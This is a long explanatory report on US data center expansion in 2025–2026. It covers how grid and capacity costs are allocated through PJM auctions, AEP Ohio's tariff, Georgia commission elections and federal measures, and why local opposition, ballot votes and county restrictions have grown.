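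The monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to unbuilt data centers that could be running by 2027/28, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

High prices have so far attracted very few of the new power plants that are supposed to bring prices back down. The July 2026 auction brought in only about 525 megawatts of new resources, including 208 megawatts from upgrades to existing plants, Utility Dive reported. That is little more than a third of what the Saline campus alone will use. PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). Developers face long waits for turbines and grid connections, and they can't be sure prices will stay high for the decades a plant has to run.

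PJM's market monitor wants new data centers either to bring their own generation or to have PJM buy power for them separately, through 15-year contracts. That would protect other customers much better than a rule about power lines. PJM has been planning a special auction for new power plants. It also planned to curtail data centers without matching generation, which would have given them a strong reason to bring their own, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026.

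### What did AEP Ohio's tariff do?

AEP Ohio had a different problem. It couldn't tell which proposed data centers would actually be built. Data centers around Columbus used about 100 megawatts in 2020 and 600 in 2024, but by then developers had asked the utility for 30,000. In March 2023, without a vote by any town council, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio. The pause lasted more than two years, longer than most local moratoria.

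The state utility commission approved a large-load tariff in July 2025, and the utility began accepting requests again. The tariff applies to new data centers of more than 25 megawatts, which includes any AI campus but not small server rooms. Factories are exempt, whatever their size.

The most important term requires a data center to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. A developer that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 100 pays grid charges on 425. This minimum payment makes it more expensive for developers to hold a place on the grid by overstating their needs.

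The contract lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the data center to reach full use, so it protects other customers for much less time than the equipment lasts. In the earlier example of a $1 billion investment paid off over 40 years, $700 million would still be unpaid after 12 years. The loss could be smaller if another customer wanted the same substation by then. DTE's contract in Saline, which lasts at least 19 years, would leave up to $525 million unpaid.

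Developers must also show that they have the money to meet these obligations, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. The minimum payment is worth little without these terms, because many developers work through subsidiaries that could go bankrupt instead of paying.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft objected that the tariff singled out their industry, and they supported a milder version. The commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate supported AEP Ohio's proposal, and the commission sided with the utility.

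Within months the queue fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Some of the missing 17,000 megawatts were probably duplicate requests, since developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and build wherever they get it first. Others may have been serious projects that lacked enough funding, moved to another state, or switched to on-site gas power. The tariff did not end construction around Columbus. Data centers were still a main source of union work there in 2026, although much of that work was on projects with earlier agreements.

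A shorter queue helps other customers because the utility can plan for a realistic number of data centers. It may also help unions and towns see which projects are likely to go ahead. But AEP Ohio's tariff covers only wires, so households in Columbus still pay PJM's capacity price, which FERC regulates and Ohio's commission can't change.

### Voters and commissioners

Governors or legislators appoint utility commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in about ten, including Georgia. Until recently, few people followed these elections. Then Georgia Power raised its rates repeatedly, partly to pay for two nuclear reactors that had gone far over budget, and began planning a huge expansion for data centers.

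In November 2025, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, each won more than 60% of the vote and unseated Republicans on the five-member commission. Data centers were only part of the reason, since the nuclear plant had already raised bills. That December, before the winners took office, the all-Republican commission voted unanimously to let Georgia Power add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers, with construction costs of at least $16 billion.

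Hubbard had won only a short term and had to run again a year later. He kept his seat on November 3, 2026, and Shelia Edwards won an open one, giving Democrats their first majority in more than 20 years (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Commission races elsewhere drew millions of dollars in outside spending, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states (Krugman, 2026, *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*).

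The new majority takes over in January 2027. Hubbard wants to begin with hearings on why bills are high, then look closely at Georgia Power's next requests for power plants and rate changes, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). The commission has the most influence when it decides on those requests. Withdrawing approval for plants already under construction would be much harder, because Georgia Power could argue that it spent the money with the state's permission.

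OpenAI's planned campus near Savannah shows why voters may distrust the utility's assurances. Georgia Power announced in August 2026 that it would supply the site, which needs about 3,200 megawatts, more than twice as much as Saline. It promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill, but the contract it released was heavily redacted (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). "Downward pressure" means that the bill should be $15 lower than it would have been without the data center, not $15 lower than it is now, and customers have no way to check that.

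Chris Womack, chief executive of Georgia Power's parent company, told investors after the election that its rate freezes and the benefits of growth gave it a "strong platform to stand on". Whether he is right depends largely on numbers in the redacted contract.

### Federal rules and promises

FERC began trying to set national rules in October 2025, when the energy secretary told it to consider how large users connect to transmission lines. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC's June 2026 orders to grid operators did not themselves change any rates, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

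In its order to PJM, FERC questioned whether the grid operator's rules did enough to stop large users' costs from shifting to other transmission customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would write the rules itself if the regional operators failed to, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). But FERC took no action outside the regional operators' territory (Bracewell, 2026). That leaves out Georgia and most of the Southeast, where utilities run their own transmission systems.

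President Trump tried to get companies to pay voluntarily. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for equipment built for them whether or not they use the power. They promised to hire locally and, where possible, to offer their backup generators in emergencies.

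The promise of new power plants matters most in a place like PJM, because it addresses the shortage of power as well as the need for power lines. It would help a lot if companies kept it on time, but a data center can open years before the plant meant to supply it, and the pledge has no deadlines or penalties. Energy market experts doubted from the start that the pledge would protect households, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026). By September, more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed it.

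Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, then introduced a bill to put part of the pledge into law. Under the standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), a large user would have to provide financial guarantees before construction and pay the "full, incremental cost" of any plant or line needed to serve it, even if the user left early. Incremental cost is the cost of the new equipment alone. Most utilities instead average the costs of new and old equipment, so existing customers help pay for an expensive new plant.

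States would have to consider this standard but would not have to adopt it. Their commissions would have one year to start considering it and two years to decide, and the same deadlines would apply to cooperatives and city utilities that set their own rates. A state that had already considered something similar could skip the process.

The original bill covered any new user of 100 megawatts or more. A House committee narrowed it to data centers in July, and steelmakers and other industrial users then dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the data center industry began to object instead. The House still passed the bill 417–3 on September 16.

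Two weeks later, a vote to take it up failed in the Senate, 57–43, three short of the 60 needed. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted to make payment mandatory. Republicans accused Democrats of denying them a win before the election, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted to proceed, including both senators from Georgia, where electricity bills had just influenced a statewide election.

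The failure probably made little difference to what customers pay. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. The bill would also have done little about PJM's capacity prices, because a data center can raise them even if no single plant is "necessary" to serve it.

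### Does making data centers pay weaken the opposition?

Payment terms have been most effective at reducing opposition from organizations that mainly care about costs. Ohio's consumer advocate supported AEP Ohio's tariff and didn't ask for a ban. The steelmakers stopped objecting to the federal bill once it no longer applied to them. Georgia's new commissioners promised closer scrutiny and cheaper power, and they could keep both promises while still allowing data centers that paid enough.

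The public has been harder to persuade. In the University of Pennsylvania's polls, opposition to a local data center kept growing in the months after the pledge. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in late August found 65% opposed, including 52% of Republicans. Different polls aren't strictly comparable, and opposition might have grown even faster without the pledge. If the pledge did reassure people, the effect was too small to show in these polls.

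One reason may be that bills have kept rising. *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (Castor, 2026) puts the average increase at more than 18% in a year and a half. Data centers caused only part of that increase, along with aging equipment, storms and fuel prices. Customers would therefore still see higher bills even if a utility made data centers pay their full share. Most people have no reason to separate the causes, particularly if the utility keeps its contract with the data center secret.

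Strict terms should therefore help a company more with a utility commission or a legislature than at a zoning hearing. The Saline contract had such terms, and many residents still opposed the campus. The Massachusetts pollsters asked people about a data center in their own community, where a fair electricity rate would not reduce the noise or prevent the loss of farmland.

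## Why do towns and voters refuse data centers?

For decades, the best-known theories of American local politics predicted that towns would compete for projects as big as data centers. In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), the sociologist Harvey Molotch argued that landowners, developers and local officials all gain when more people and businesses use the land, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Newspapers and utilities usually join them because growth brings customers. Molotch thought this alliance ran most American cities, and that the growth it promoted often left ordinary residents with higher taxes, more traffic and more pollution.

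The political scientist Paul Peterson made a similar prediction for a different reason in *City Limits* (1981). He argued that a city can't stop businesses or workers from leaving, so if it turns investment away, it loses tax revenue to its neighbors. Officials have to pursue development even if no developer lobbies them. President Trump put it more bluntly in 2026, writing that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

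The growth machine is easy to find in data center towns. Miklian recounts that leaders in Prineville, Oregon, set aside land for economic development decades before Facebook arrived. In Saline Township, the landowners, the utility, the construction unions and the governor wanted the campus, but growth machine theory doesn't explain why the township board refused it.

Miklian argues that a company's threat to build elsewhere gives it power only over people who want the project. Residents who oppose the project would be happy for the company to build elsewhere, though in some places they would give up a lot of money.

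### What a town gains by saying yes

In 2024, the Virginia legislature's auditors found that data centers provided about 31% of Loudoun County's revenue. Virginia's local governments tax the servers as well as the buildings, and companies replace servers every few years. Data center revenue and rising house prices allowed Loudoun to cut its property tax rate from about $1.30 per $100 of value in 2010 to about 80 cents in 2025. On a $700,000 house, the difference between those rates is about $3,500 a year.

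A small place can gain even more per person. The extra tax revenue that Saline's developer predicts comes to nearly $1,000 a year for each resident. A data center also costs a local government little to serve, whereas new houses that paid the same taxes would bring children to educate.

But very few residents will work in a data center. Data centers in Georgia typically employ 30 to 60 people full-time, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of the state's data center policy. A large campus employs more because it has several buildings. Oracle's valuation of the Saline campus still works out to about $96 million for each of the 450 promised jobs, while Hyundai's car plant near Savannah cost about $900,000 per planned job.

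Local politicians have usually promised voters that growth would bring jobs. If a project brings few jobs, most residents benefit only through the local budget, and tax breaks reduce that benefit. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told her that rural Texans saw politicians who were closing their schools "giving billions to data centers".

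Data centers often impose costs on people who don't receive the revenue. In Georgia, most of the tax revenue goes to state or county governments, while people who live near a data center may pay higher utility bills for new substations and water systems.

Secrecy also makes it hard for officials to argue that a project is a good deal. In Clarksville, Arkansas, opposition to a $6.6 billion data center began only after developers started clearing trees, according to *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026).

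### What residents and officials say at meetings

The best evidence on how people argue about data centers comes from Rauh, Reece and Simko's *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (2026). They searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that did so rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by the spring of 2026, far higher than the share for casinos, drug treatment clinics or sports arenas.

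The researchers split the relevant parts of these meetings into about 10,000 short passages and had a language model label the topic, speaker and tone of each. Where only officials spoke, the tone was favorable on balance by about 25 percentage points. Where members of the public did most of the talking, it was unfavorable by about 60 points.

Land use, infrastructure, electricity and water were among the most common topics, each appearing in roughly 25 to 40% of discussions. Noise and traffic came up in 10 to 15%. People spoke most favorably about economic development.

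Some of the gap between residents and officials may come from the choice of meetings. A controversial project draws a crowd, and officials may be just as critical of it as the residents are. The model's tone labels also matched a human reader's in 76% of test passages, although the model rarely confused support with opposition. Still, a gap of about 85 points is too large for labeling errors to explain much of it.

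Opponents make similar arguments online. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analyzed 798 Reddit posts and more than 100,000 comments. About 43% of the opposing arguments concerned water, power and other resources, and 34% concerned secrecy or how officials chose the site. The study counted as opposed any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health, so it is better evidence of what opponents argue than of how many there are.

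### How fast has opinion changed?

People who speak at meetings or post online usually feel strongly, but polls show that many other Americans also oppose data centers near them. In late 2025, the pollster Ipsos found that 47% opposed an AI data center near their community (Tom's Hardware, *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*). In an NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 election, 76% of voters said they would oppose one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

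| When | Pollster | What the pollster asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Ipsos | An AI data center near their community | 47% |
| March 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | A data center in their area | 49% |
| July 2026 | University of Pennsylvania | A data center in their area | 61% |
| Late August 2026 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | A data center in their own community | 65% |
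| November 3, 2026 | NBC News exit poll | A new data center in their community | 76% |

The two Pennsylvania polls are the best measure of the change because the same pollster ran both. The 76% figure covers only people who voted, in a year when many candidates campaigned on the issue, so it probably overstates opposition among all adults. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, found 65% opposed and fewer than 20% in favor.

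Opposition crosses party lines but is strongest among Democrats. In the poll that TechRadar reported, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 percentage points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. The gap was 63 points among rural voters, who live where developers want to build many of the largest campuses.

A 2026 Pew Research Center survey, quoted by Koyama and colleagues, gives some of the reasons. It found that 39% of Americans thought data centers were bad for the environment, while 4% thought they were good for it. On home energy costs, 38% saw a negative effect and 6% a positive one, and on the quality of life of people nearby, the figures were 30% and 6%. Many people had no firm view on these questions, so some opponents of a local data center may not have a specific harm in mind.

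However, Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, reported in 2025 that 45% of people it surveyed expected a data center to help their community and only 19% expected harm. It conducted the survey before most of the rise in opposition.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in the November 2026 elections were as hostile to data centers as poll respondents, even though they may have been turning down a specific project and its tax revenue rather than a hypothetical one. They decided 41 local measures in ten states on November 3, and 40 of the results went against data centers, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), an article for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Miklian counted 42 questions in eight states, all of which went against data centers.

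The exception in Ballotpedia's count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Miklian's count is unanimous because he included only questions specifically about data centers, and Harwood's measure covered all large industrial projects. Without Harwood, Ballotpedia has 40 measures in nine states, so each list must include a few votes that the other left out. The press has also printed totals of 45 and 46, probably because nobody keeps an official list. None of these lists shows a second win for data centers that day.

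A ballot measure in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved another large development. Voters rejected it 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The vote did not decide whether to accept a data center, since the city council had already rezoned 320 acres for the developer Applied Digital in September 2025 and the measure would not have affected that project. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had argued that the reviews would cost too much for a city of that size. Residents who supported the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

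Elsewhere, opponents of data centers won by wide margins. In Miklian's data, they received between 60% and 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Voters approved all 26 binding proposals for bans, pauses or conditions on developers, and rejected all six binding proposals to permit a project or make an arrangement with its developer. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings for a proposed $6 billion data center.

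Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, about 80% voted against data centers, and in Granville, Ohio, which voted for Kamala Harris, 82% did.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned campus of up to 1.4 gigawatts, about the size of the one in Saline.

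### Why the voting towns aren't typical

Towns usually vote on data centers because some residents are already angry. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September. Residents who are happy with their data center, or haven't heard of one coming, have little reason to petition. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, and a single citizens' group, Conserve Ohio, helped ten of the state's cities and villages.

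Petitioners also need enough signatures and a legal right to a vote. In Wilmington they had to collect 1,122 valid signatures, 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance rather than let people vote on it. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists these and other attempts that never reached the ballot.

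The median town vote was 77% against data centers, almost the same as the 76% in the national exit poll, so the towns that voted may not be much more hostile than the rest of the country. If so, data centers would lose a vote in most places that held one, though their defeats in 40 of 41 votes don't mean that 98% of American towns would refuse them.

How much local opposition matters depends on state law. Caltech researchers found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, yet 12 Michigan counties had bans and only one Texas county did. Texas counties have very little power over zoning, so residents who oppose a data center outside city limits often have no local board that can refuse it.

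The next vote after November had the opposite result. On December 1, Clarksville residents approved up to $55 billion in bonds for the data center whose construction had surprised them earlier in the year (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). In this kind of arrangement, the company repays the bonds, leases the property from the city, and makes negotiated payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. Opponents had collected 425 signatures to force a vote on each of the two bond ordinances, but rejecting them wouldn't directly have stopped construction (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

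By early December 2026, Americans had decided 49 data center measures that year, including Clarksville's two, and only three had gone in the industry's favor. All three were in towns where a data center was already going ahead. It makes sense that people would worry more about losing revenue once they can no longer avoid the building, but the pattern could be a coincidence. Even with a large campus already under construction, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over big new tax districts in April, by 66% to 34%. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote on restrictions later in December.

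### The comparison with fracking

New York towns had a similar argument in the early 2010s over fracking, which releases natural gas by pumping liquid into rock at high pressure. More than a hundred adopted bans or pauses before the state banned fracking. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) studied which towns passed bans between 2010 and 2013.

Dokshin found that towns where companies most wanted to drill rarely passed bans, because many landowners hoped to earn money from gas and opposed them. Most of the bans came from towns at the edge of the drilling region, where people worried about the risks but few expected to profit. *No Fracking Way*, another study of New York's towns, found that bans were most likely where residents were most vulnerable to water contamination and had little history of oil and gas drilling.

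Data centers put nearly every town in the position of towns at the edge of the gas region. A gas deposit can lie under thousands of properties, and each owner may be able to lease drilling rights. But a data center developer buys land from only a handful of people, such as the three farmers in Saline, and the other residents just live nearby. Molotch's alliance of landowners is then very small, and its members may be moving away.

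This probably helps explain why fracking did better with voters. In May 2013, voters in Youngstown, Ohio, rejected a proposed fracking ban by 3,821 votes to 2,880, according to The Dish's *Frack Me* (2013). In November 2026, data centers lost all 21 ballot measures in Ohio.

Dokshin also found that the reasons for the bans changed. As fracking became a national issue, Democratic-leaning towns began to ban it even if they had no gas underneath them. In Miklian's data, 256 of the 445 counties with local restrictions on data centers had no recorded project. Some of them may also be responding to a national issue, but many may have been preparing for a proposal, because a data center can go almost anywhere with land and power. Republican towns have also restricted data centers, which suggests that they haven't yet become a party issue in the way fracking did.

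### Is it about AI?

People who use AI oppose local data centers almost as much as people who don't, which suggests that dislike of AI isn't the main reason for opposition. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 64% of people who don't use AI were opposed, compared with 60% of both light and heavy users. Heavy users were more optimistic about what AI would do for the country, but most still didn't want a data center nearby.

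Campaigners mostly hear about money and resources. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Peter Hubbard, the Georgia utility commissioner, said he heard most about affordability, with data centers "a very close second" because people thought they used up water, electricity and land while paying little tax (Society of Environmental Journalists, *The Data Center Resistance Has Arrived*). Both men were campaigning partly on bills, so they may have met more people who cared about bills.

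*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that physical effects can't be the main reason for local opposition. It points out that data centers now have less local support than coal plants, which measurably raise the death rate around them. Telling people about a data center's actual costs and benefits also changes few minds. This is a good reason to doubt that opponents are weighing noise and water use, but it isn't evidence that they are thinking about AI. They may distrust what the developer tells them, or resent paying for a project that makes very rich companies richer.

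Neither the study of public meetings nor the NBC exit poll can show whether people oppose data centers because of AI. The researchers who studied the meetings didn't include AI in their list of topics. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the pollsters asked about the two together. A better test would describe the same building to some people as an AI data center and to others as an ordinary warehouse that uses as much power.

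On the evidence so far, bills, land and distrust probably explain more of the local opposition than fear of AI. AI still matters indirectly, because demand for it is why companies want to build such large data centers in so many new places at once.

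## How often does local opposition stop or delay a project?

Voters sided against data centers almost everywhere they had the chance in November 2026, but most announced projects have not been canceled so far. Miklian could match 898 American projects to a county and a month of announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 388, 95 had been canceled, and 415 were still only plans.

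About 11% of the projects had failed, or 20% excluding the 415 still waiting. Opposition probably didn't stop all 95 of the failed projects, because some probably ran out of money or couldn't get enough electricity. The final share could be much higher or lower, depending on what happens to the 415.

The answer also depends on what counts as stopping a project. Miklian distinguishes five outcomes: a government adopts a restriction, the restriction covers a particular project, the project takes longer, the developer abandons it, or officials approve it on different terms. Saline Township got a five-week delay and better terms, although many residents wanted the developer to leave.

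### What happened to energy projects

Researchers have studied opposition to energy projects for much longer than opposition to data centers, and their results differ a lot, partly because they started from different lists of projects.

For *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012), the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed environmentally risky energy projects. They chose the communities because of the proposals, whether or not anyone had protested. They examined how much opposition arose and what happened to each project, and found very little organized opposition. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but the book helps correct the impression left by famous fights like Shoreham.

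*Prevalence and Predictors of Wind Energy Opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) covers protests, lawsuits and other signs of opposition to more than 1,400 wind farms in the United States and over 160 in Canada between 2000 and 2016. About 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones met significant opposition. The share grew from roughly one in ten in the early 2000s to about one in four by 2016. The study counts a wind farm as opposed even if it opened on time despite a lawsuit, so it doesn't measure how often opposition stopped or delayed a project.

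In *Movements Shaping Climate Futures*, Temper and colleagues (2020) used an online atlas of environmental conflicts to examine 649 cases of resistance to fossil fuel and low-carbon energy projects around the world. In more than a quarter of the cases, the project was cancelled, suspended or delayed, which they counted as a success.

In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers* (2024), people at about 60 companies estimated that a third of their applications over the previous five years had been canceled and about half had been delayed by at least six months. They named local zoning rules, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes. These rates include cancellations and delays from every cause, and developers may prefer to blame the neighbors or the grid rather than their own planning.

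The measured success rate of local opposition depends heavily on which projects a researcher counts. Suppose companies propose 1,000 wind farms. People fight 170 of them, which is the American share in the study by Stokes and colleagues, and they stop or delay a quarter of those, which is close to what Temper and colleagues found. The success rate is then 25% of the disputed projects, but about 4% of all proposals.

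Both rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. A company choosing a site wants to know the 4%, because it can't yet tell whether anyone will object. Residents who have already organized should look at the 25%. (The two studies cover different countries and technologies, so the 4% is an illustration rather than an estimate.)

*Sources of Opposition to Renewable Energy Projects in the United States* (Susskind et al., 2022) examined 53 projects that opponents or regulators had delayed or blocked. About half of them never went ahead. That is good evidence that such delays are serious, but the study can't be used to estimate how common delays are because it included only projects that had run into trouble.

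Even a complete list of proposals would omit any site that a developer dropped privately, for example after a discouraging phone call with a mayor.

### Counting the disputed data centers

The most widely quoted figures on data centers are based on disputed projects. They come from Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells detailed versions of its reports to businesses.

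| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $152 or $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers the 16 projects, and its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gives the spring 2025 figures. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both dollar totals for 2025, and its *Q1 2026* shows the jump in early 2026. The count of 48 comes from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

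Opposition seems to have disrupted fewer projects after that. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported a drop to 45 projects in the second quarter. The number of opposition groups leveled off. It had more than doubled in three months, from 396 to 833, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026), but then rose only to 843. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that opponents were losing. Developers may have begun avoiding hostile places, or local pauses may have kept them from filing applications that people would have fought.

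The best count for the third quarter comes from Relae, a climate firm formerly called Carbon Direct. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026) in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Relae's figures exclude delays, so the 16 do not represent a fall from 45. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and ended four more by banning data centers through zoning, while developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren (2026) in *Data center cancellations double*. Relae valued all 16 at $64 billion, which is coincidentally the same as Data Center Watch's first total.

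The number of cancelled projects is much lower than the number blocked or delayed. Fortune reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If those figures cover the same projects as Data Center Watch's, only about half of the 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025 had been cancelled, and fewer than a third of the 75 in early 2026.

These counts are also hard to turn into a rate. The 20 projects from the spring of 2025 were two-thirds of those Data Center Watch was tracking, according to The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*. A year later, the 45 projects were more than half of the large ones it had begun to track that quarter. But the group looks for opposition, so the projects it tracks are probably more controversial than average. The two quarters of 2026 add up to 120 projects, about 5% of the 2,191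 in Miklian's inventory. That comparison is also rough, because the inventory includes older projects and some disputes may appear in both quarters.

### What "delayed" and the dollar values can hide

Data Center Watch's first report is the easiest to check because it describes all 16 projects. It counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition. It counts a project as delayed if it is behind its original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

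Delays in the report range from a few months to near defeat. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 and the city council overruled it in August, which left the project five months late. In Warrenton, Virginia, a court stalled an Amazon data center for at least a year, and voters removed every council member who had supported the project. In Powhatan County, Virginia, supervisors had already approved a $3 billion project in a 3–2 vote when the report came out, but the report still counted it as delayed because it needed a substation and power lines that residents might fight.

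Some delays also turn into refusals. More than half of the $46 billion in the delayed category was for one campus in Prince William County, Virginia, whose opponents were appealing the county's rezoning. They later won in the state's Court of Appeals.

The dollar totals depend heavily on a few large projects. A single proposal near Phoenix accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, which Data Center Watch counted separately.

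The total includes a project's full announced value whether the project is five months late or permanently stopped. Most of this money was never spent, so the total does not measure losses. Three of the 16 projects had no publicly announced value and added nothing to the total. The $79 million listed for Santa Clara is what the developer paid for the property.

Even a well-known project may have no agreed value. The Saline campus is worth $4.8 billion in the township's settlement, $16 billion according to Fortune and $43 billion according to Oracle. The five-week refusal could therefore add any of these amounts to a national total. Megawatts would better measure how much computing power opponents affect, but the headline totals don't include them.

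The causes of delays and withdrawals are even harder to determine. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since projects also depend on utilities, subsidies and the market. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250-megawatt data center after protests and petitions. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, Rogelberg reported. Both the opposition and the ordinance changes could have been causes, since public anger often leads to zoning changes.

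Many data centers would be late even if nobody objected. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due to open that year would be delayed or might never open. The causes included opposition as well as shortages of power and grid equipment. If a third of all projects run late, some that face protests will be late for other reasons.

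### Where and when local governments act

Miklian's study avoids some of these problems because it starts from projects and local rules, whether or not anyone protested. He built an inventory of 2,191 projects from two public databases, federal permit and facility records, and data from the research group Epoch AI. He counted the phases of one campus as a single project. He then matched the projects with restrictions from *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset compiled by Michael Bommarito.

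By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centers. They adopted 534 in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 in the eight years before that. The 445 counties are about 14% of all U.S. counties, but much less than 14% of the country is closed to data centers, because the count includes a county even if only one of its townships has a pause.

Of the counties with a recorded project, 27% had a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one. But so many more counties have no recorded project that they still account for 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions. Another 147 had a project on record by the time of their first restriction. In the remaining 42, the project appeared later or Miklian couldn't establish the order.

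Some of the 256 counties may have had a proposal that never reached a public database. Others were clearly reacting to events in neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Harpersville, Alabama, paused applications for six months because developers had approached nearby towns. Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal either, but it banned data centers through 2031 because of concerns about its water supply.

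A study of disputed projects would miss nearly all of these places. If such rules deter developers from proposing projects there, the count of cancelled projects understates how effective opposition is. No one has measured how often that happens.

Local governments that restricted data centers after a project was announced usually did so quickly. Miklian followed 274 counties from before their first recorded project announcement. In 33 of them, the first restriction came in the month of the announcement or the next five months. It came in the following six months in only nine counties, and in the second year in 12.

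Ordinarily, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction in a given month. In the six months beginning with an announcement, the monthly rate was about 1.8 percentage points higher, which adds up to around 10 points over the period. Despite this large increase, roughly seven out of eight counties did not adopt a first restriction in those six months.

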